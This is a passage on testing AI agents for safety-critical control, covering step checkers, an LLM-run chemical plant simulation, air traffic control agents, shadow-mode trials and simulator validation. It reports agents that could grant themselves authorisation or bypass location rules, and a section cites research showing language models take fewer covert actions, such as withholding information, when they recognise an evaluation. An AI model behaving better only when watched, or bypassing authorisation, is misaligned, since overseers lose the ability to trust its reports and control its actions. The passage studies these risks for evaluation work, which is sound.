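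The checker keeps a simulated model of the situation, including where aircraft and records are and who has authorised what. When the agent proposes a step, the checker applies it to a shadow copy of this model and tests the result against rules about place, timing and content. It then undoes the step, and commits it only if the verdict allows. Only accepted steps stay in the model, where they build up, so the checker can detect a step that completes a harmful combination.

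Kekatos and colleagues first tried this on nine harmful sequences and nine harmless ones. A simpler checker that judged each step without considering earlier ones missed six of the harmful sequences and refused three of the harmless ones. A checker with only one kind of rule (place, timing or content) let seven of the nine harmful sequences through. A checker with all three kinds stopped every harmful sequence and refused no harmless one, provided it refused possible violations as well as definite ones. The researchers wrote the harmful sequences with their own rules in mind, so other people's attacks might get through more often.

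They then ran 400 closed-loop episodes with a scripted planner that wasn't programmed with the rules for sharing casualty records. The checker cut the share of episodes with rule violations from 77% to zero, but it also cut the share in which the record reached a medical facility from 100% to 85%.

That drop came from correct refusals, not false rejections. The checker refused at least one step in 308 episodes, and in 80.5% of those the planner went on to find an acceptable alternative. In the remaining 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so refusing was correct. A score based only on completed missions would have penalised the checker for those correct refusals.

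A separate set of randomly generated tests exposed false rejections. The checker refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data feed, because two parts of the program looked up the same authorisation under different names. The hand-written harmful sequence that used this kind of feed contained no authorisation, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. Anyone testing a checker needs plenty of legitimate proposals as well as harmful ones.

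The checker also had gaps that no rule could fix. Three of the agent's tools could bypass the location rules and put a record in a forbidden place, and the agent could grant itself the authorisation it was supposed to get from someone else. The researchers closed both gaps.

### Does checking improve the outcome?

A checker with low error rates might still make little difference, for example if the planner rarely proposes anything useful. The chemical plant experiment measures the effect on the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a hypothetical plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eight ordinary controllers run the process, and 11 protective interlocks act when something goes badly wrong. Six of them stop the plant.

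The agents work above these layers and can't override the interlocks. They can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a spare pump, use equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. Each proposal contains up to three commands, and an agent gets up to four attempts per decision. There are 20 scenarios, half with a single fault and half with two or three. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the agents' proposals:

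- No validation. The first proposal that passes a format check goes to the plant.
- A language-model judge. A second call to the same model reviews the proposal in words, without simulating anything.
- A digital twin. A copy of the plant simulates each proposal, and also no action, for 30 minutes. The checker looks for a proposal that restores normal operation. If there is none, it takes the best one that improves on doing nothing.
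- ADMIT gates T0 to T3. ADMIT stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions, and its gates are fixed rules. The agent must submit a complete record with its proposal (T0), cite evidence that exists in a trusted log (T1) and name the relevant hazard (T2). Gate T3 covers authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and whether the action is reversible.
- ADMIT gates T0 to T4. The last gate adds a 30-minute rollout and the margin rule from the battery example.

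Four small language models served as agents. The number in three of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters. GPT-5 nano appears twice because Vyas and Mercangöz also tested it in an earlier set-up, where it could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the later set-up, agents acted once when a fault appeared and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

With no agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with each agent and checker.

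| Agent | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the later set-up, the three larger models had between 5 and 8 stops with some form of validation, far fewer than 18, but they had only 7 without validation. Most of the improvement came from having an agent rather than from checking its proposals. Checking helped more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, perhaps because it had more chances to do damage. But the two set-ups also differed in how they diagnosed faults and reported rejections, so we can't tell why from this comparison.

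The digital twin is the closest match to the trials described so far, and its results are surprisingly modest. With no agent, losses came to about $399,000 compared with fault-free operation, and the savings in the next table are relative to that figure. The savings mostly reflect the number of stops, because Vyas and Mercangöz assumed that each stop cost $20,000.

| Agent | Saving, no validation | Saving, digital twin | Seconds per decision, no validation | Seconds per decision, digital twin |
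|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | $179,000 | $260,000 | 21 | 167 |
| GPT-5 nano | $233,000 | $232,000 | 8 | 118 |
| Qwen3 8B | $235,000 | $234,000 | 66 | 336 |
| Mistral 7B | $235,000 | $234,000 | 76 | 405 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $109,000 | $131,000 | 138 | 109 |

The twin and the plant were the same model, with the same equations and the same starting state, including the faults active at that moment. The twin's forecasts could be wrong only if they missed a later event, such as a new fault or the end of an existing one. No twin of a real plant or satellite is that accurate, and the experiment did not test how a twin performs when its model is wrong.

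A near-perfect forecast made no difference to the number of stops for three of the models, so something else was limiting their performance. Most combinations of agent and checker failed in seven scenarios. In four of these, the condenser had lost most of its cooling, and a separate search found no available single action that would keep the plant within its limits. The right response in those four is to call for human help or shut down in a controlled way. The other three involved the leaking drum. A checker can reject a bad proposal or pick the best of several, but it can't supply a good one that the agent didn't propose.

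Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had a related problem. With no validation, it did nothing in the four scenarios where a single pump failed, although starting the spare would have helped. With gates T0 to T3, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The gates contain no model of the plant's physics, so they could not predict that this would work. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record and reading the reasons for any rejection may have helped the model produce a usable command, but they did not test this separately.

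Llama did worse with the language-model judge, with 15 stops instead of 13. The judge was the same small model reviewing its own work, so the two calls may have shared the same mistakes. But each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

The acceptance rate was also a poor guide to the number of stops in these results. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted its first proposal in only 3% of decisions, yet this combination had 5 stops, the joint lowest in the experiment. The agent revised its proposals, and when none of them restored normal operation, the checker could still use one that was better than doing nothing.

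The simulated plant also stood still while the agents and checkers worked, which is the stopped-clock error described earlier. In the fastest scenario, the plant stops 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) after a pump fails. Mistral 7B with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds to decide. On a running plant, that would have left nine seconds before the plant stopped, minus the time needed to notice the fault.

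### Safe results and safe methods

In all these experiments, a proposal counts as good if the simulated result is good. Air traffic controllers have a stricter standard. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applied that standard to two agents in BluebirdDT, a digital twin of UK airspace. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet a set of constraints.

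The researchers adapted the basic course that NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, gives its trainee controllers. The agents and their developers could use about 30 practice exercises, but three 30-minute test exercises stayed hidden until the assessment. An instructor watched each test and wrote a graded report. A certified assessor read the reports and marked the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

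In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The developers used the assessor's comments to revise Hawk, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. In August, Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

Yet the assessor recorded that neither agent broke the course's minimum separation, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The assessor objected to how the agents kept the aircraft apart, and noted six occasions when Hawk failed to "ensure" separation. A controller ensures separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, the controller might tell an aircraft to climb to 1,000 feet below another one. Letting it climb through the other's level fails this standard if separation depends on a turn that the controller will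 order two minutes later.

A checker that looked only for lost separation would have passed both agents. Satellite planners can make the same mistake. An imaging plan may keep the battery above its minimum charge only because the ground station sends a "stop recording" command just before the eclipse. If that contact fails, the camera keeps running. Engineers can test for this with another rollout in which no later command arrives.

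Mallard similarly simulates each plan before it issues an instruction. The simulations cover normal conditions, changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots, and 15 minutes in which the aircraft receive no instructions. After every change, it simulates the whole sector again, since moving one aircraft out of the way can put it in the path of another. If it can't find a safe plan, it sends the conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure. So far they have reported only early tests on a few simple exercises, and Mallard has not yet taken the full trainee assessment.

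Expert grading has its own weaknesses, including disagreement between graders. Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade the same 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

Grading is also slow because an instructor has to watch each 30-minute exercise. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so the same exercise would take 36 seconds, and it can calculate numerical scores during the simulation. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical scores that reflect the instructors' judgements, including whether an agent has ensured separation or merely kept it.

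## What does agreement with human operators show?

Having experts grade every decision is slow, but control room operators already make expert decisions all day. In shadow mode, engineers can compare each of the system's proposals with what the operators did at the same moment and measure how often they match. A high match rate shows that the system tends to choose as the operators do, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the system were in charge.

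The agreement rate can mislead even as a measure of similarity, because operators send no command at most decision points. Suppose the operators sent nothing at 970 of the 1,000 decision points in a log. A planner that never proposes anything agrees with them 97% of the time. A far more useful planner, which matches 25 of the 30 interventions and proposes 20 more where the operators sent nothing, agrees 97.5% of the time. Engineers therefore need to report separately how many of the operators' interventions the system matched and how many it added.

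### What live data is good for

Shadow mode works best for questions that don't depend on what would have happened if the proposals had been carried out. Real telemetry has missing packets, clocks that jump, and sensors that stick on one value for an hour, and a simulator includes these faults only if somebody thought to add them. If a blank battery reading makes the planner crash, or if the planner slowly fills its memory over three weeks, engineers can find out while the operators keep flying the satellite.

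Early runs on a real spacecraft do reveal software failures. Advanced Space uploaded NNEP, its software for calculating manoeuvres, to the small spacecraft CAPSTONE. The first experiment triggered a software failure mode, which accidentally tested the onboard error handling.

Shadow mode can also show whether the software on the vehicle behaves like the copy on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trained control network usually gives the same output for the same observations. Engineers can therefore download the onboard copy's observations, feed them to the ground copy and expect identical proposals. A mismatch suggests a fault in the processor, the timing or the installed version.

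The disagreements are often more informative than the agreement rate. Operators might decline the planner's proposal to image the valley at 14:10 for several reasons. If they knew that the camera was running hot and the planner had no data on this, the planner needs better inputs. If they picked another pass that was just as good, nothing needs to change. If they missed the flood alert, the control room's own procedures need review. A reviewer can work through 40 disagreements in a few days, whereas reading all 1,000 decisions would take weeks.

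Reviewing only the disagreements misses errors that the planner and the operators share. If both rely on the same outdated orbit estimate, they can agree to point the camera at the wrong valley. Engineers should also check a random sample of the agreements.

### AstroForge's planned trial

AstroForge, a California company that hopes to mine asteroids, has announced a deep-space shadow trial of Solo, its AI system for coordinating a spacecraft's onboard functions. Wall (2026) reported in *'Without a single command from the ground'* that Solo is to run in shadow mode on the DeepSpace-2 spacecraft before it controls another spacecraft, Autonomy-1, in 2027. The company says Autonomy-1 will complete its whole mission without commands from Earth after it separates from the rocket.

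According to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, which quotes the company's statement, Solo sits on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physics. Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what to do next.

With so many sensors, the trial could usefully measure false alarms. If each sensor caused only one false alarm per 10,000 hours, Solo would raise about six a day. According to Aerospace America, the journey to the asteroid should take three to nine months, so even the shortest journey would bring more than 500 false alarms. Engineers could ignore them on DeepSpace-2, but on Autonomy-1 Solo might interrupt the mission each time.

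Delay will make agreement harder to interpret. Solo can react to a reading at once, while the ground team must wait for the data to reach Earth and may then decide with more information, or after the situation has changed. If Solo proposes switching off a heater at 09:00 and the team does so at 15:00, the two decisions could count as an agreement or a disagreement, depending on how much delay the scoring rule allows. AstroForge would need to choose that rule before seeing the results.

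DeepSpace-2 had not launched by mid-November 2026. AstroForge announced in June that it had finished assembling the spacecraft, which is to travel with Intuitive Machines' lunar lander mission, IM-3. The mission's web page, AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2*, gave a launch date in the fourth quarter of 2026. But in late October, Foust's *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (2026) listed IM-3 among the lunar missions that would miss 2026. Intuitive Machines is aiming for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA's schedule lists the mission for early 2027.

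The delay could disrupt the order of the two tests. Autonomy-1 is due to fly in 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket, and first flights often slip. If Autonomy-1 launches on schedule, AstroForge may have only a few months of shadow data by then, or none. The missions also differ, since DeepSpace-2 is heading for an asteroid and Autonomy-1 will operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. Months of good proposals from Solo on DeepSpace-2 would be reassuring about how it handles sensors and faults, but would not test how it handles COMPASS.

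### The missing outcome

When the system and the operators disagree, the vehicle carries out only the operators' choice. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 decisions. The result is good in 874 of the 920 decisions where they agree and in 66 of the 80 where they disagree, so the operators have 940 good results. The outcomes of the system's 80 rejected choices are unknown, so its total could have been anywhere from 874, if all had failed, to 954, if all had succeeded. The log therefore can't show whether the system is better or worse than the operators, even if each decision has no effect on the next.

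Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods for estimating how one decision-maker would have performed from a log of another's decisions. A standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new system would have made more often than the operators did. Precup, Sutton and Singh adapted it to sequences of decisions in 2000, in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. For single decisions the estimate is:

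estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged decisions, xᵢ is the situation at decision i, aᵢ is the action the operators took, and rᵢ is the score of the observed result. π is the probability that the system would take that action in that situation, and μ is the probability that the operators would.

Suppose the operators face 100 similar situations, with a 10% chance of choosing an extra imaging pass in each. They take the pass 10 times, and 7 of those passes give a good result, which scores 1. The planner would always take the pass, so each logged pass gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each skipped pass gets 0/0.9 = 0. The estimate is (7 × 10)/100 = 0.7, so the planner should succeed about 70% of the time.

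Suppose the operators never take the pass. All 100 logged decisions then get a weight of zero, and the estimate is zero whatever the passes would have achieved. If the engineers score harm instead of success, the estimate is still zero, and the planner looks perfectly safe. The formula produces no error, because the log contains no case that would require dividing by zero. The method requires that operators have some chance of taking every action the system might take, a condition known as overlap or support. Spacecraft operators follow written rules, so they often have no chance of taking the actions that engineers most want to know about.

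A second condition is that the log includes the information the operators used to decide. If they took those 10 passes only when a colleague had told them the sky was clear, the 70% success rate reflects clear skies, but the planner would also take the pass under cloud. The weights can't correct for this difference unless the log includes the colleague's message.

The problem is worse for long sequences because the estimator multiplies the weights for all the decisions in a sequence. If a planner always makes the same choice in the same situation, and operators have a 90% chance of making that choice each time, only about one in 38,000 sequences of 100 decisions will match the planner throughout. A matching sequence gets a weight of about 38,000, and all the others get zero. A realistic log would probably contain no matching sequence.

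Engineers can use a model to predict the results of actions the operators did not take. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) uses such a model and corrects its predictions with the logged results. But if the operators never took a particular action, there is no logged result to correct the prediction, and the estimate comes entirely from the model. For a spacecraft, this usually means relying on the simulator again.

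Another way to get the missing results is to let the vehicle carry out some of the system's choices. When operators consider two plans equally acceptable, they could choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. This would give the estimator sound data on both plans. But the trial would no longer be non-actuating, and it would provide no data on plans that the operators consider unacceptable.

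### How disagreements build up

If disagreements are independent, a system that agrees with the operators on 99% of decisions will still disagree at least once in about 63% of 100-decision sequences (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At each disagreement, the system would have sent the vehicle down a different path, so a 99% agreement rate alone does not show that it is nearly ready to replace the operators.

Disagreements often cluster, for example during a sensor fault. If they come in runs of ten, the same 99% agreement leaves about 90% of the sequences with no disagreement, while the rest contain long stretches of it. The rate per decision is the same whether disagreements are scattered or clustered, so engineers should also report how many whole sequences contain no disagreement.

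In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, from 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much damage a small error rate can do. They consider a system that imitates an expert over T decisions. The expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and each decision costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. In the situations that the expert gets into, the system disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε. Their result is:

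expected total cost of the system ≤ expected total cost of the expert + T²ε

The system does exactly what the expert would do until their first disagreement, and the chance of at least one disagreement in T decisions is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the system may be in a situation it has never encountered, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining decision, or at most T in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

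With 100 decisions and 99% agreement, the limit on extra cost, T²ε, is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The whole sequence can cost at most 100 anyway, so this limit rules out no possible outcome. To guarantee an extra cost of no more than 1, the system would have to agree with operators on at least 99.99% of decisions. If engineers know what share of whole sequences contain a disagreement, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit of T times that share. At 99% agreement, that limit is about 63 if disagreements are independent and 10 if they come in runs of ten.

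These are worst-case limits, and many mistakes do far less damage. A satellite that takes one imaging pass too many may recharge on the next orbit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) takes such recovery into account. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost over T decisions with error rate ε is at most uTε. With u = 2, 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, this limit is 2 instead of 100.

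But in this second result, ε is the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into, which shadow mode doesn't measure. Engineers can estimate it by letting the planner control a simulated satellite, pausing at various points to ask the operators what they would do next. The paper's training method, DAgger, similarly collects the expert's answers in situations the learner has reached, then trains the learner on them.

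### Open-loop scores in driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agreement with humans predicts driving ability by scoring planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path matches the path a human driver took. The closed-loop score covers factors such as collisions, progress and comfort while the planner drives in a simulator. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop figures here are for simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

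| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which combines PDM-Closed with a learned forecast | 84 | 92 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates several paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |

PDM-Open came closer to the human path than any other planner in the table, yet it received no information about other vehicles, only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion. Those inputs are often enough to predict where a human will go, because a car moving steadily along a lane usually continues to do so. When PDM-Open had to drive, it scored worse than the simple rule.

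PDM-Hybrid scored twice as high as PDM-Closed in the open-loop test, but the two drove equally well. The hybrid changes only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead. In closed-loop driving, the planner replans long before the car gets there, so the change has almost no effect.

*Bench2Drive*, published by Jia, Yang and colleagues in 2024, found a similar mismatch among systems that drive from camera images. UniAD-Base had an average path error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 45.8 out of 100. TCP-traj had more than twice the error, at 1.70 metres, but a better driving score of 59.9. AD-MLP had the largest error, 3.64 metres, and the lowest driving score, 18.1. Path error was therefore useful for identifying a very poor system, but unreliable for choosing between better ones.

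These results count against one kind of open-loop measure, distance from the human's path, but others do better. *NAVSIM*, which Dauner and colleagues released in 2024, projects a planner's proposed path a few seconds ahead through recorded traffic and measures progress and time to collision. The test is still open-loop because the other cars don't react to the planner, but its scores matched closed-loop results better than distance measures did.

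*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues in 2025, also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Before the test, the researchers generate synthetic camera views from positions near the recorded car, with different headings and speeds. The planner responds first to the real scene and then to the synthetic ones. Views close to where its first plan would have taken the car count for more in the score. The planner therefore has to deal with being half a metre off course, without a step-by-step simulation.

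Pseudo-simulation scores had an R² of 0.8 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains. The corresponding correlations are about 0.89 and 0.84, so the older method already predicted closed-loop scores fairly well. Both comparisons use simulated driving as the standard, so any errors in the simulator affect them too.

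Research at Waymo offers some further support for open-loop measures. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models of increasing size on 500,000 hours of driving. Both open-loop and closed-loop performance improved with more computing power. The two kinds of score may have improved together because the models belonged to one family, whereas the planners in the 2023 comparison worked in very different ways.

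Open-loop tests are therefore useful for choosing which version of a planner to put through a slower closed-loop test, especially when the versions are similar and the score measures consequences instead of distance from a human's choice. They can't establish how often the chosen version would fail in service. Spacecraft engineers could also apply the idea behind pseudo-simulation by rerunning the planner on each logged decision with the battery five or ten percentage points lower, or with the camera two degrees off target. A planner that proposes another imaging pass in every case probably can't recover from its own overuse of the battery.

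### Operators who see the proposals

Agreement is evidence about the system only if the operators decide independently. If they see the system's proposals before deciding, some will follow them, and the agreement rate will rise even though the system hasn't improved. For example, if operators would have disagreed with 20% of proposals on their own but go along with a third of those, the rate rises from 80% to about 87%.

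In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly AI suggestions can influence radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Flight controllers do a different job, often in teams and with written rules, so the size of the effect may differ. But the study gives little reason to expect that experience alone will protect them from it.

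This influence also undermines the trial's isolation. An operator who accepts a bad proposal and types in the command sends it to the satellite, even though every technical barrier worked. Hiding the proposals until operators have recorded their own decisions prevents this and keeps the comparison fair.

A trial that hides the system's proposals from operators shows nothing about how people and the system would work together. If the system will eventually advise operators instead of replacing them, engineers need a second trial in which operators can see the proposals. A simulator is the better place for this trial because engineers can insert wrong proposals and count how many the operators catch.

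### Models that recognise a test

Large language models pose another problem because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

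Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave models opportunities for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to the task. They found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. The same effect in a trial would make a planner look more honest than it would be in service. The scenarios were artificial and the models are no longer the newest, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a satellite planner.

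Shadow mode can make a test harder to recognize, because its telemetry comes from a real mission and has none of the oddities of an invented scenario. But if a planner proposes turning the camera and the next telemetry shows that the camera never moved, that is strong evidence that nobody is carrying out its proposals. Engineers can remove more obvious clues, such as instructions that include "this is a trial".

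Removing the first clue is harder. Engineers could restart the planner before each decision so that it doesn't remember its earlier proposals, but this would also change a planner that relies on memory in service. They could instead run the same planner in a closed-loop simulation, where the camera does turn, and compare its proposals with those from the trial in matching situations. A consistent difference would be a reason to investigate, though memory or an unrealistic simulator could also cause it. The problem hardly arises for a small network that controls attitude, because its inputs are typically a few numbers about the satellite's motion and contain no description of the trial.

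## How far can the simulator be trusted?

Most of the checks described so far depend on a simulator's predictions. In the flood example, the imaging pass failed because the predicted charge was half a watt-hour below the 40 watt-hour floor. Before relying on such a prediction, engineers have to find out whether the simulator solves its equations correctly (verification), whether those equations match the satellite (validation), and whether the match holds for the decision they are making (applicability).

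A verification error can be as simple as a time step that is too long. Suppose the simulator advances in ten-minute steps and treats each step as fully sunlit or fully dark, depending on the light at its start. A 35-minute eclipse then lasts either 30 or 40 simulated minutes. If it lasts 30, the 18-watt load uses 9 watt-hours instead of 10.5, the lowest simulated charge is 41, and the simulator approves the pass. Engineers can find this kind of error without telemetry by shortening the step until the answer stops changing. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this solution verification and distinguishes it from code verification, which checks that the program contains everything in its design and nothing more.

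Validation compares the model with the real world. If the satellite's heaters draw more power than expected and the real load is 20 watts instead of 18, the eclipse uses 11.7 watt-hours. Shortening the time step won't correct the simulator's estimate, because even an exact solution would use the wrong load.

Applicability depends on the conditions in which engineers have compared the simulator with the real satellite. For example, they may have checked the battery model against a year of eclipses in which the camera was off and the charge never fell below 45 watt-hours. The imaging pass would take the battery to about 40, where the model hasn't been checked. In NASA's terms, this use is outside the domain of validation. NASA's standard requires a use assessment, in which analysts compare each proposed use of the simulator with its approved uses. If they go beyond the approved uses or the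 tested conditions, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. The warning is necessary because a simulator will usually produce as precise a number at 30 watt-hours, where it is untested, as at 60.

### Where the errors come from

Model discrepancy is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real vehicle does under the same conditions. It has several common sources.

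| Source | Example on the imaging satellite |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The model uses the battery's capacity at launch, but the battery has since lost a tenth of it |
| Missing physics | The solar panels bend during a turn, but the model treats them as rigid |
| Idealised sensor | The simulated star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's attitude from the stars, never suffers from glare |
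| Simplified fault | A simulated sensor fails by going silent, while the real one keeps sending its last value |
| Timing | Simulated commands take effect at once, while real ones wait for other traffic on the data bus |
| Outdated vehicle state | The simulation starts with an empty memory, but the satellite still holds yesterday's images |

Engineers can often correct a wrong parameter by adjusting it until the model fits the telemetry, but the same kind of adjustment can hide physics missing from the model. For example, if a failing battery cell makes the charge fall faster than predicted, engineers could raise the modelled load and get a good fit on ordinary orbits. The model might then mispredict the charge on an orbit with an imaging pass.

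Several errors can also combine in one failure. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulated gripper flexes in an idealised way, and the simulated clock lacks the small irregularities of a real control loop. A better model of the gripper would not fix the timing error, so engineers need separate evidence for each.

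### Predictions against telemetry

Engineers can measure the discrepancy by rerunning past operations in the simulator. They give it the satellite's state at the start of an orbit and the commands the satellite then carried out. They let it run without further corrections and compare its predicted telemetry with the real data.

This comparison needs data that the engineers did not use to tune the model. With enough adjustable parameters, a model can match the tuning data closely and still predict new orbits badly. If there is telemetry from 60 eclipses, the engineers could tune the model on the first 40 and test it on the last 20. Dividing the data by date is safer than choosing individual readings at random, because readings a minute apart are nearly identical, and a model tuned on one will almost automatically match the other. If the engineers change the model after seeing the test results,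 those 20 eclipses become tuning data too, and the next test needs new eclipses.

The next table shows invented results for the 20 test eclipses. The error is the predicted lowest charge minus the measured one, and for simplicity it is the same for every eclipse in a group.

| Measured lowest charge | Number of eclipses | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 46 watt-hours | 12 | −0.2 watt-hours |
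| 42 to 46 watt-hours | 6 | +0.1 watt-hours |
| Below 42 watt-hours | 2 | +1.5 watt-hours |

The average error is only 0.06 watt-hours, partly because positive and negative errors cancel. The average absolute error is still just 0.3. But in the two deepest discharges, the prediction was 1.5 watt-hours too high, perhaps because the model assumes that the battery behaves the same way at every level of charge. A pass with a predicted minimum of 41 watt-hours could therefore take the real battery to 39.5, which is below the floor.

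Two eclipses are too few to measure that error well. Operators keep satellites away from their limits, so telemetry is scarcest where accurate predictions matter most. Engineers can collect the missing data by testing a spare battery on the ground, or by discharging the one in orbit slightly further than usual under supervision. Until they have that data, they can require a larger margin for any proposal that goes near the floor. They should also report errors separately for predictions an hour ahead and a day ahead, because small errors in the load add up over time.

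### When more detail changes a decision

Adding detail to a simulator takes time and computing power, and it won't improve every decision. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) sets out simple and detailed models for spacecraft power, attitude control, navigation and communication. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University and JPL, then used simple models to simulate a small spacecraft's approach to a distant asteroid or comet.

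In the simple power model, the solar panels have constant efficiency and the battery has constant capacity. A detailed model would include shading, ageing, temperature and the energy lost in converting the panels' voltage to the spacecraft's. Leaving out the conversion losses makes the forecast too optimistic.

In the simulated mission, the software starts a charging cycle when the battery charge falls to 30%. Charging takes priority over course corrections, which take priority over sending data to Earth. A small error in the power model therefore matters mainly when the charge is near 30%. Suppose the simple model forecasts a charge of 33% after a course correction but leaves out 3 watt-hours of conversion losses (an invented figure). Those losses are 3.75% of the total capacity of the spacecraft's two 40-watt-hour batteries, so the real charge would be 29.25%, and the spacecraft would turn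 its panels to the Sun before doing anything else. If the forecast were 60%, the same losses would leave 56.25%, and the spacecraft would not need to start charging.

Agia and colleagues ran only the simple models, so they did not measure how often extra detail would change a decision. Engineers could measure this for their own mission by running the same proposals through a simple and a detailed simulator and counting the verdicts that differ. If none of 1,000 verdicts changes, and many of the proposals came close to a limit, the simple simulator is probably good enough for that use.

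How detailed the simulator must be also depends on the layer under test, because an attitude controller needs a finer model than a planner. Simple attitude models treat the spacecraft as rigid, but vibration and large turns can bend its solar panels. This bending lengthens the time the spacecraft needs to settle and can make a controller unstable even if it was stable in a rigid simulation.

The asteroid mission's simulator used the same rigid-body equations from which the attitude controller was derived, so the controller's mathematical guarantees automatically held in simulation. The simulator also gave the software the spacecraft's exact position and attitude. Good control under these conditions is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a real machine, as it is in *OperAItor*, where the twin and plant were identical.

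### Replacing a simulated camera with a real one

In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*, Golan, Zin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of replacing computer-generated images with images from a real camera. At Stanford, they tested software that guides a servicing spacecraft towards another satellite. For the long approach, which began 75 kilometres away, the real camera viewed a tiny display through lenses. For the close approach, a robot arm moved the camera around a scale model of the satellite, while lamps imitated sunlight and light reflected from the Earth.

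| Measurement | Software test | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| Long approach: error in estimated position, first waypoint | 45 m | 184 m |
| Long approach: error in estimated position, last waypoint | 3.4 km | 7.8 km |
| Long approach: total change in speed from manoeuvres | 7.15 m/s | 6.28 m/s |
| Close approach: average error in estimated position | 91 mm | 181 mm |
| Close approach: total change in speed from manoeuvres | 32.8 mm/s | 43.5 mm/s |

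Position errors were roughly twice as large with the real camera as in the software tests, both for most of the long approach and on average at close range. Golan and colleagues conclude that software tests greatly overestimate how well the system navigates at long range. Some features of the simulated orbits did match well, though, and the paper's abstract describes the two kinds of test as consistent.

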